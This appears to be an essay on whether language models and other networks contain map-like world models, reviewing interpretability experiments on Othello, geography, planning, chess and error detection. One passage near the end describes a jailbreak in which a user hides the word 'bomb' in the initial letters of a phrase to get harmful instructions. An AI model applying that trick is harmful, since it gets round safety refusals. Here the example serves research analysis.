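If a network trained on text and one trained on pictures arrange things in the same way, the arrangement is less likely to be a quirk of language. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* with 14 models of each kind. They averaged a vision model's activations over many pictures of a thing, and a language model's over many sentences containing its name. They used some of these pairs to find the rotation that best aligned the two spaces, then applied it to things they had left out. In the best case, the correct word was among the 100 nearest of about 79,000 candidates for 64 per cent of these things. Shuffling the words reduced this to about 0.1 per cent. Larger language models did better on this test than smaller ones.

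Li and colleagues argue that language models and vision models have only the world in common, so any similarity must come from both modelling it. That is too strong, because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write about, and the best-scoring vision models had learned to sort pictures into categories that people had named. Models trained on unlabelled pictures are better evidence, and they scored lower but still far above chance.

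Huh and colleagues went further in 2024 and proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which predicts that as networks grow, they will converge on a shared representation of reality whatever data they learn from. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, they found the ten nearest pictures according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counted the overlap. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this and found an overlap of 13.5 per cent, against about 1 per cent by chance. When they searched 15 million items instead of 1,024, the overlap fell to 0.8 per cent, while pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still overlapped by 35 to 62 per cent.

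With only a thousand pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may just be other vehicles in both the vision model and the language model. With millions, the nearest neighbour in the vision model is a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same make of car. Longer captions improved the match between the models only up to about 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organize the details differently, and they compare this to von Uexküll's idea that each species has its own *Umwelt*. This counts against full convergence, but it doesn't show that the language model's details are wrong, since a car's make and pose are both facts about the world.

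Some results are more favourable. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the agreement between language and vision models reflects subtle distinctions that people also make. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the directions in which moving a model's activations makes it more likely to produce each word or picture label. A single rotation mostly aligns the language models' directions with the vision models' directions, so the agreement extends to how activations affect the output.

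### Untrained networks, rival targets and use

Any score of this kind needs a baseline, because two networks can be highly similar through their shared design rather than anything they have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity between language models on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. Shared design is less of a problem for Li and colleagues, because an untrained language model would have no information linking "lemon" to pictures of lemons. A control that takes less computation is to shuffle which text goes with which picture and recalculate the score. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this 500 times for each of 204 pairs of models.

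Comparison with a baseline cannot show which of several matching things a structure represents. The main candidates here are the world and the text about it, and researchers need cases where the two differ to tell them apart. Barenholtz suggests testing places whose location differs from what the words around their names would suggest. French Guiana might be one, since it borders Brazil but people writing about it often mention France, the French language and the euro. If a model's activations place it clearly in South America, the model must have learned more than which words generally appear near the name, although it would still have learned this from text.

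Even then, the model might not use what the probe finds, as Gurnee and Tegmark accept. So they looked for single units whose incoming or outgoing weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe, and found some whose activity tracks the location of both cities and natural landmarks. They regard this as very strong evidence that the model uses the information, because nobody trained those units to track location. The finding suggests that parts of the network respond to the same direction as the probe, but testing whether this affects what the model writes requires changing the activations.

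## Tests of whether language models use the structure found in them

Changing a language model's activations can show whether the model uses the information that a probe finds in them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite a study in which erasing information about singular and plural from models' activations made the models worse at matching verbs to their subjects. To establish structural representation, an experimenter also has to find out whether the model relies on a match with the world or with how people write about it.

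### The test Williams proposes

Williams suggests adjusting the geometry of a layer in two separate conditions, one that makes the activations match the real world more closely and one that makes them match the statistics of words more closely. If the model relies on the real relation between countries and capitals, the first adjustment should improve its performance more than the second in some layer. Loosening the match with the real world should also reduce performance more than loosening the match with the statistics.

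The test can work only where the two structures differ. Williams's examples are Australia and Nigeria, where the largest city probably appears with the country's name more often than the capital does.

| Country | Capital | City that people mention most |
|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Paris |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney |
| Nigeria | Abuja | Lagos |

An experimenter can't use France to separate geography from usage, because any change that brings "France" and "Paris" into line with geography also brings them into line with usage. The two are even harder to separate for places on a map if, as Karkada and colleagues argue, word counts mostly follow distance. An experimenter would have to look for places where they don't, perhaps including French Guiana.

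What counts as word statistics is unclear. A simple count of cities mentioned alongside Australia favours Sydney, but a count limited to sentences about capitals favours Canberra. Language models can learn very detailed statistics, and the more detailed these are, the less they differ from the facts. Facts that most writers get wrong would therefore make better test cases than Canberra. The two adjustments would also have to be equally large, with random changes of the same size as a control.

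Nobody appears to have published a run of this test by late 2026, but several experiments carry out parts of it.

### Changing a square on a game board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. They also trained a copy without the games that began on one of the four possible opening squares. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent, so memorizing games can't explain the model's accuracy.

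They then edited the activations until a probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. If the new board allowed eight legal moves, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted as errors the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 positions, the edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, they reduced it from 2.59 to 0.06. Because the network had never been trained on a game that led to such a board, this second result is good evidence that it works out its moves from the state of the squares.

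Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the same network uses a simpler code than Li and colleagues had thought, recording whether a disc belongs to the player about to move rather than whether it is black. Suppose a direction in the activations has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and a white disc does the reverse. Each colour averages zero across turns, so a linear probe for colour finds little. Linear probes classified about 75 per cent of squares correctly by colour, and up to 99.6 per cent by "mine" and "yours". Adding a vector for a disc's new owner reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

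From about the middle of a game, the network often computed the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. By then few squares are empty and more of them are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use the board and the shortcuts in parallel.

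These are the cleanest interventions so far, but they change what is on a square, not which squares are neighbours. The theory of structural representation concerns the effect of changing the relations themselves, as when a bridge is drawn in the wrong place on a map, and these interventions are more like marking the bridge as closed. Othello also can't separate structure in the world from structure in the text. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found the board's layout in all of them. The layout therefore isn't peculiar to one small network, though finding it doesn't show that the larger models use it.

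### From countries to capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, came closer to testing relations. They took the vector that leads from "Poland" to "Warsaw" out of one of GPT2-Medium's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. They then replaced the output of six such layers with this vector while the model read a repeated nonsense phrase, "table mug free China". Although nothing in the phrase suggests capitals, "Beijing" became the model's top prediction.

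Across Merullo and colleagues' list of 248 countries and territories, the vector raised the correct capital, on average, from about 10th place among the possible next words to about 3rd. The capital came first in 21 per cent of cases. The vector had no effect in 37 per cent, which they suspect is partly because the training text contained too little about some countries. Occasionally the result was the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. When the answer was already in the prompt, the model could still give it without many of its feed-forward layers, so the mechanism seems to be for recalling facts from training.

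*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a similar intervention on ordinary sentences. With a country-capital vector added, GPT-J continued a sentence about a visit to Belarus by placing the visitor in Minsk.

These experiments show that a model can use a consistent direction from countries to cities. But they don't compare that direction with an alternative, and for most countries the capital is also a city people mention often. A better test would use a sentence about a holiday in Australia. If the model normally continues it with "Sydney" but switches to "Canberra" when the vector is present, the vector must carry more than a general association between country and city. The vector might still have come from what people write about capitals.

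### Moving cities on the inner map

The experiment most like Williams's is in *More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023), which studied GPT-Neo and DeBERTa, each with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The researchers trained a probe to read a city's coordinates from the activations. They then changed the activations in 80 small steps to move the probe's reading either towards the city's true location or away from it, and checked whether GPT-Neo could still complete a sentence saying which country the city is in.

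| Change to the activations | Accuracy | Average change in the score of the correct country |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | Up by 0.0018 | +0.01 |
| Away from the true location | Down to nearly zero | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so better coordinates had little to add. Another possible explanation is the method itself. Suppose each step changes the reading in proportion to its error, as happens with a squared-error loss, one of the two losses they used. If steps towards the truth multiply the error by 0.8, then an error of 10 degrees is practically zero after 80 steps. If steps away multiply it by 1.2, it grows to

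10 × 1.2⁸⁰ ≈ 22 million degrees

Almost any network would fail with activations that far from normal, whether or not it used them as a map. (Their other loss, distance over the Earth's surface, can't grow without limit.)

Chen and colleagues ran a related test with a better control. They trained a classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Moving activations in earlier layers towards the city's true location made the classifier more accurate, moving them away made it less accurate, and adding random noise made no difference. When they moved Tokyo's activations towards Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. Of all their results, this one most resembles the predictable error that a distorted map would cause.

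Williams would score the answers of GPT-Neo and DeBERTa by how probable they are in text, not by whether they are true, because both models had only been pre-trained. His more important reservation is that Chen and colleagues adjusted only the match with real geography. Pushing Tokyo's activations away from Japan on the map presumably also pushes them away from the words people use about Japan, and either change could explain the fall in accuracy.

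### Interventions on larger models

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7 billion parameters, on several kinds of spatial problem. Replacing activations in the middle layers with those from a different route reliably shifted the model's answers towards that route. But the spatial information was fragile and didn't last from layer to layer. The model also encoded it in largely different ways for problems about relations, orientation and coordinates, whereas biological maps supposedly use the same cells for many tasks.

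The experiments on invented families by Qin, Cohen and Reddy remain more informative about structure, because they produced specific wrong answers about relations.

Other interventions show that a state affects a model's output without showing that its relations to other states do. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When researchers at Anthropic fixed it at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge. The experiment didn't depend on how this direction was related to the directions for other landmarks, so on its own the direction is more like a frog's bug detector than a map.

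*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes the condition that the vector for a combined spatial relation should be the sum of the vectors for its parts. For example, if "above" is (0, 2) and "left" is (−3, 0), then "above and left" should be (−3, 2). An experimenter could alter the vector for one basic relation and check whether answers about every combination that includes it go wrong in the same way.

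### A street map that doesn't fit together

One can test, without looking inside a network, whether its behaviour as a whole is consistent with a single map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions, such as "north, east, east", for journeys through a Manhattan street network with 4,580 intersections. Given a new starting point and destination, the transformers produced a possible route at least 96 per cent of the time.

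The usual test asks only whether the next move is legal, which can be far too easy. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random and ignores the board will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are so rarely full. They therefore propose two stricter measures:

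- **Compression.** Two routes that reach the same corner, with the same destination ahead, should leave the same onward journeys open. The score is the proportion of cases in which the network treats two such routes alike.
- **Distinction.** Different corners should leave different journeys open. Suppose four onward journeys are possible from corner A but not from corner B. The network accepts three journeys from A that it rejects from B, and two of these are among the four. Its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 2/4.

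| Journeys in the training data | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random wandering | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A linear probe identified the current intersection from the activations in 91 to 99 per cent of cases. But the network trained on shortest routes treated two routes to the same intersection alike only one time in ten, so its next step depended on the route already taken as well as the current intersection.

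Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map that best fitted the directions from the network trained on random wandering. The result had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They made a second map from correct directions with random errors added at the network's error rate, and it looked much more like Manhattan. So the network's mistakes weren't just random errors added to an otherwise accurate map.

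The researchers also tested the networks with detours, replacing some turns at random with other legal turns. When they replaced 1 per cent of turns, the proportion of valid journeys from the network trained on shortest routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. When they replaced 10 per cent, it fell to 8 per cent. For the network trained on random wandering, 74 per cent of journeys were still valid when three-quarters of the turns were detours.

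Chatbots showed a similar pattern on logic puzzles about seating. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21. Compression scores for the eight models tested ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. All of these models are now several generations old.

### Orbits without gravity

In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested what a network carries over from its training to a new task. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems until its predictions were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. This should have been easy if it had learned Newton's physics, since the force follows from the masses and the distance.

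The model's predictions were poor. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fitted them, it found a different, meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses and positions.

They applied a more general version of the test, which they call an inductive bias probe, to Othello. They randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, trained a network further on 100 labelled games, and had it predict the labels of other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that organizes games by their boards should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and often give different labels to games that don't. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, no better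 than the 0.71 of an untrained one. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while the untrained one scored 0.84.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, reply that the failure with orbits came from details of the set-up. Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the order of the bins only roughly (R² of 0.86). A network that can't measure distance accurately is unlikely to find a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up.

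The network then learned to fit ellipses to the planets' paths, as Johannes Kepler had done in the 17th century. When they also restricted its attention to the most recent positions, it learned to use forces. Newton's laws allow this because, over a short time Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. With a long record of the path, the network can fit a curve instead.

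Planets move in ellipses, so the network with the long record had also found real structure. A test for forces alone would have counted this as a failure. As with the hippocampal cells that code for distance to a reward, a poor match with one target doesn't rule out a match with another. But Liu and colleagues chose their changes knowing what physics the network ought to find, so their results show what transformers can learn with suitable help, not what ordinary training produces.

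### Whether patchy structure is enough

The two kinds of test give consistent results for one version of Othello-GPT, the network trained on random games. This is the network Nanda and colleagues edited, and it also did well on compression and distinction and handled detours when Vafa's team tested it in 2024. A version trained on championship games failed both measures and broke down as soon as there was a detour, although its results on the older tests were similar.

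The 2025 results on Othello seem to clash with this, since training on the game didn't make a transformer any more likely to treat identical boards alike on a new task. One explanation is that the networks keep only what they need for the next move. When Vafa's team trained networks to reconstruct the whole board, the reconstructions often had discs of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. This fits the late-game shortcuts that Nanda and colleagues found. It is also compatible with the success of the edits, which were scored by legal moves too. A network may use its encoding of the board for the task it was trained on without relying on it when learning a new one.

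Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to accept both sets of results. They argue that language models contain a range of mechanisms, from memorized phrases to compact general rules, and that finding crude ones doesn't show that better ones are absent. The question should be which mechanism a model relies on in a given task. Ordinary standards for maps, which tolerate omissions, support their view. Vafa and colleagues count a street map as recovered only if the network allows every possible journey and no impossible one, so a tourist map that left out one alley would fail. O'Brien and Opie's definition of structural similarity requires only some of the parts to match.

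In the street-map study, the network with the most coherent map also handled detours best, which is some evidence for Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's view. But that network was also trained on far more journeys than the others, including many odd ones that resembled detours, so its training might explain both results. To find out whether the map itself helps, researchers would have to make one network's map better or worse without changing anything else.

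Patchiness limits what a structure can represent. An incomplete map is still accurate about the streets it shows, but if its parts contradict one another, no city could match all of them at once. At best, each part represents its own neighbourhood. In the extreme case, each part covers a single turn, and the network has something closer to a set of memorised turns than to a map. The networks trained on shortest routes may be near this extreme, given how quickly they failed once they had to leave a familiar route.

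## Action, offline use and error detection in language models

A patchy structure could still be a map if it functioned as one. On Gładziejewski's account, a map must resemble its target, guide action, work when the target is out of reach, and let its user find out that it is wrong. He had animals and people in mind, and the last three conditions are awkward to apply to a system that has only received text. Models that run programs, search the web or steer a robot raise fewer of these difficulties.

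### What a token is aimed at

A driver uses a map to decide where to turn, but a text-only model can act only by adding tokens to a text. When it answers "Warsaw", one could call that answer an action directed at the text, the person reading it, or Poland.

It is doubtful that a model acts at all during pre-training, because its guesses never enter the text. The next token always comes from the training document. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) mentions this as a possible reason why models plan so little. If a model would have written "a" before "accountant", the document supplies "an" anyway, and the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning and ordinary use, the model's tokens become part of its input, so a bad choice makes the following ones harder.

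It is also unclear whether the network or the chatbot built from it is what acts. The network only produces probabilities, and a separate procedure uses them to pick a token. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* therefore treats questions about representation as mainly about the network, and questions about action as mainly about the chatbot.

Goldstein and Levinstein set a strict standard for action, asking whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find chatbots' behaviour in games suggestive but the evidence as a whole inconclusive. Bender and Koller focus instead on intention. They emphasize that the octopus in their thought experiment has no intention to communicate, so its messages wouldn't count as actions towards a reader. Gładziejewski's account of predictive processing is also demanding, because it ties successful action to staying alive,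 and nothing a language model writes keeps it alive in that sense.

Williams is more permissive, since he asks only whether a structural match explains the system's success at its task, and that task can be answering truthfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière require that states with the right history influence what the model writes, and they leave open whether the model performs linguistic acts. Beckmann and Queloz compare a network's features to ideas as the philosopher John Dewey understood them, where people test an idea by the consequences of acting on it. A network learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if doing so improves its predictions.

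The permissive reading better fits the purpose of the condition, which was to show that a structure does something for its system, not that the system has intentions. But under this reading, much depends on whether the model's task is to predict text or to get the facts right.

A language model can satisfy the strict reading more easily when it uses tools. A command that deletes a file or turns a wheel has its effect whether or not anybody reads it. Williams describes software that operates a web browser as an intermediate case between chatbots and robots. The model may receive only text from the browser, but a booking it makes there changes who has a seat on the train.

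### Why decoupling comes too easily

A text-only model never has direct contact with coconuts or Paris, so all its computation about them happens in their absence. It therefore seems to meet even the strong version of Gładziejewski's decoupling condition by default.

A printed table of word frequencies also meets the condition of offline use. Suppose the table records that "milk" follows "coconut" 30 per cent of the time in some collection of text and "oil" follows it 20 per cent of the time. A simple program could use the table to write, even though the table has no contact with coconuts. The condition was meant to separate maps from devices that merely pass on the effects of whatever is present, but it can't do this for text-only models if everything inside them satisfies it automatically.

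A map is detachable from the terrain it represents, but its user can also visit that terrain. She can plan a route through Paris at home, then walk it and check whether a church is where the map shows it. A text-only model can't walk the route or make that check, and one might say that it was never coupled to Paris in the first place.

However, a map of Rome in the year 100 is still a map, even though nobody can visit the city as it was then. The archaeologists who drew it worked from traces the city left behind, and could correct it when they dug up another wall. Text is also a trace of Paris, though a less dependable one, since people write about imaginary streets as well as real ones. So the ability to visit can't be essential. It seems more important that the same structure can work both with and without incoming evidence about its target.

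A text-only model receives new evidence through its prompt, so a useful test of decoupling is whether the model computes anything about things the prompt hasn't supplied, such as a word it will write later. Decoupling is easier to understand in a model with tools, which can open a file and then plan a change to it without opening it again. The model usually still has a copy of the contents in its context, but that copy will be wrong if another program changes the file in the meantime.

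### Planned words

The best-known evidence that language models compute ahead comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model's second line compared his hunger to a starving rabbit's. To find out how the model produced this line, they built an approximate copy of the network from 30 million features, components that are often active for one recognizable concept. They then tested their hypotheses by changing those features in the original network.

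Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. They also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. In the carrot poem, they tried the intervention at each token in turn, and it worked only at the line break.

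This is strong evidence for these poems, but Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. It is also unclear whether a plan to write "rabbit" has anything to do with rabbits. In one poem about rain, adding the "rabbit" feature produced a line that ended in "hare", so the feature seems to encode more than a sound or a spelling. But it might encode only how people use the word.

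In another of their experiments, the model had to complete a sentence with the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The word "Texas" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but features for Texas were active. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using a representation of the state to reach its answer, although it could have learned the link between states and capitals as a fact about text.

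### How common planning is

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if an inner state causes a later word and also shapes the words leading up to that word so that it fits. They tested the Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the correct article depends on a noun that hasn't appeared yet. The smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it, and did worse when they switched off its features for the coming noun.

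Couplets were harder. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme, the larger models produced a new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words did.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it at the end of a couplet's first line. This changed the second line's rhyme and the words before it. Shifting the rhyme to "-ight", for instance, made one model end its line with "a golden light" instead of joy that "will sing". They also removed the last word from the models' own second lines and had the models complete these lines without seeing the first. Every model restored the intended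 rhyme more often than chance.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) suggest an explanation for the disagreement. They swapped activations between poems with different rhymes, either at the first line's last word or at the line break.

| Model | Could a probe read the coming rhyme at the line break? | Effect of a swap at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Changed the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples |
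| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Almost none |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Almost none |

In the last two models, only swaps at the rhyming word had much effect. These models apparently retrieve that word when it becomes relevant. Maar and colleagues got consistent effects by changing the same word, so in some models the change may have altered a record of the old line rather than a plan for the new one. Ma and Rui also checked ordinary prose, where probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies.

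Models also seem to stick to a plan for longer by looking back. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model lists of two to four tasks, such as checking whether any words in a list are palindromes. They used 122 of the model's attention heads to describe the next task three tokens before the model began writing the code for it, and more than 90 per cent of the descriptions were at least partly correct. Copying these heads' signal from a Python program into a C++ program made the model carry out the task in C++ about 87 per cent of the time, so the signal specifies the task but not the tokens used to write it.

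But a transformer can't carry an inner state forward indefinitely, because each step to a later token uses up a layer. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps rereading the instructions and comparing them with the code so far. When they changed what the attention heads read from the instructions halfway through a task, the model switched to a different task. The model is still computing about something absent, since the finished code doesn't exist yet, but it depends on the instructions in its context to do so.

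### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a network that plays chess, where the future has a much clearer structure. The network, part of the engine Leela Chess Zero, receives a position and gives each legal move a probability without trying out any moves. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate.

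For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered version of the position and copied the activation for a single square from the altered version into the original. The most interesting square was the one where the player's second move would end, like the rook's square in the example. Copying its activation in one of the later layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. For a move that started with a probability of 0.5, and so with odds of 1, this gives

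new odds = e^(−1.88) ≈ 0.15, so new probability = 0.15 / 1.15 ≈ 0.13

Excluding the altered square and the square where the first move ends, the most sensitive square in each puzzle gave an average reduction of only 0.55, which would lower the probability to about 0.37. A probe also decoded the player's second move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy.

Some of the network's attention heads link squares that are a knight's move apart, and others link squares along the paths of bishops or rooks. Jenner and colleagues think the network uses these links to work out what a piece could do after a future move. Another head passes information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. Setting that link to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This is closer to testing a relation than the edits to Othello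 boards, which changed what was on a square. But the researchers cut the link instead of redirecting it, so they didn't produce the predictable mistake that a redrawn map would cause.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. However, the network isn't a text predictor, and its training targets already contained the results of looking ahead, because it learned to predict which moves a search program would examine most (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*).

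Sandmann and colleagues also found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead worked much as usual, but later layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers steered the network against this bias, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. A structure can therefore compute the right answer offline without determining what the system does.

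Choosing between routes on a map also involves considering the one you don't take. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for signs that language models' activations represent the rejected path. A probe that detects only the chosen path can still identify the rejected one by elimination. Sion therefore compared pairs of tasks in which the model made the same choice but a different rejected option led onwards. The probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, not reliably better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Sion doesn't conclude that the models never represent unchosen paths, since the probe may have missed them.

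### What a deployed model has instead of a training loss

Once developers release a language model, they normally stop using the loss to correct its weights, and nobody supplies the correct next token. An animal's senses keep correcting its predictions throughout its life. If Bickhard is right that a system must be able to detect some of its own errors, a released model needs another way to detect them.

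One possible signal of error is unfamiliarity. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. They found "can't answer" features that are active by default. Features for familiar names suppress them, so when asked about Michael Jordan, the model answers "basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

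This circuit tracks the model's own knowledge rather than facts about the world, so it would treat a real but obscure athlete and an invented one the same way. It can also be wrong about that knowledge. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. His familiar name had apparently weakened the "can't answer" features, although the model didn't have the answer.

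A signal in a language model that a statement is false detects a conflict with what the model learned from its training. This is also a conflict with the world only where that training was correct and up to date. If Poland moved its capital, even a probe that had perfectly separated true statements from false ones would still classify "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" as true, because nothing in the model would have changed.

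Even a correct internal assessment may have no effect on what a network does. Leela's network both chooses moves and estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues examined, it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it had chosen. These ratings don't affect the choice of move unless an outside search program compares them.

Models have some access to their own states, but it is unreliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the sum roughly and working out the last digit separately. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done this, it described the standard method of carrying the one and showed no sign of noticing the discrepancy. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model and asked about its internal state. In some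 circumstances, models noticed the insertion and correctly named the concept. Some could also distinguish their earlier internal states from text they had received. Noticing an insertion is evidence that a model can detect something wrong with its own states, but the inserted concept needn't misrepresent anything in the world.

Models also sometimes change course in the middle of an answer, because what they have written becomes part of their input. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a user hid the word "bomb" in the initial letters of a phrase and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word, began to answer, and refused in the next sentence. The text it had written conflicted with what it had learned to refuse. The comparison that Sen Sharma and colleagues describe, between the instructions and the code so far, is between two texts. A model that finds an arithmetic mistake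 in its own working is likewise comparing two pieces of text or two calculations. This can lead it to the right answer, but if both rely on the same false belief, they will agree and the comparison will not reveal the error.

Feedback from tools can reveal a conflict with something outside the model and its text. Suppose an agent writes a program to count the days between two dates, and the program returns 29 when the answer should be 30. The "29" reaches the model as text, so the agent is still secluded in Hohwy's sense, but the number depends on what the program did.

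An agent that gets this report can rewrite the program, but its weights normally stay the same. In Gładziejewski's terms, the agent has changed its current hypothesis but not its model. It may make the same mistake in the next session unless it has saved a note or its developers have trained it on the result. Feedback also helps only if the model responds to it. Sen Sharma and colleagues report that models of the size they studied, which are much smaller than today's leading ones, don't robustly pursue a goal when an unexpected obstacle gets in the way.

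### Which models meet which conditions

A strict reading requires that a model's outputs affect the target itself, that the same structure work with and without evidence from the target, and that the system detect conflicts with the target. A permissive reading requires only that success depend on the target, that the structure work without contact with it, and that the system detect conflicts with text or with its own states. The results for targets such as Paris are roughly as follows.

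| Kind of model | Action | Offline use | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only, with pre-training alone | Neither reading, unless accurate geography helps it predict text | Permissive only | Little evidence on either |
| Text-only, fine-tuned for truthful answers | Permissive only | Permissive only | Permissive only |
| Uses tools | Both, where a tool affects the target | Both, if the structure still works between reports | Both, where a tool reports on the target |
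| Controls a device | Both | Both, if the structure still works when the sensors can't reach the target | Both, where the sensors show the result |

The entries for tools and devices describe what such systems can do, because the planning experiments only tested models producing text or choosing chess moves. If the target is the text itself, a text-only model meets the conditions better. Claude's planned rhyme guided the words leading up to it and was active before Claude wrote the line, so it meets the first two conditions even on the strict reading.

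Gładziejewski requires a single structure to meet all the conditions, whereas this evidence comes from different structures in different networks. The "rabbit" feature guides what the model writes, but nobody has shown that its relations to other features match anything. Leela's links between squares match the moves of the pieces and contribute to its choice of move, but the network cannot detect errors in them.
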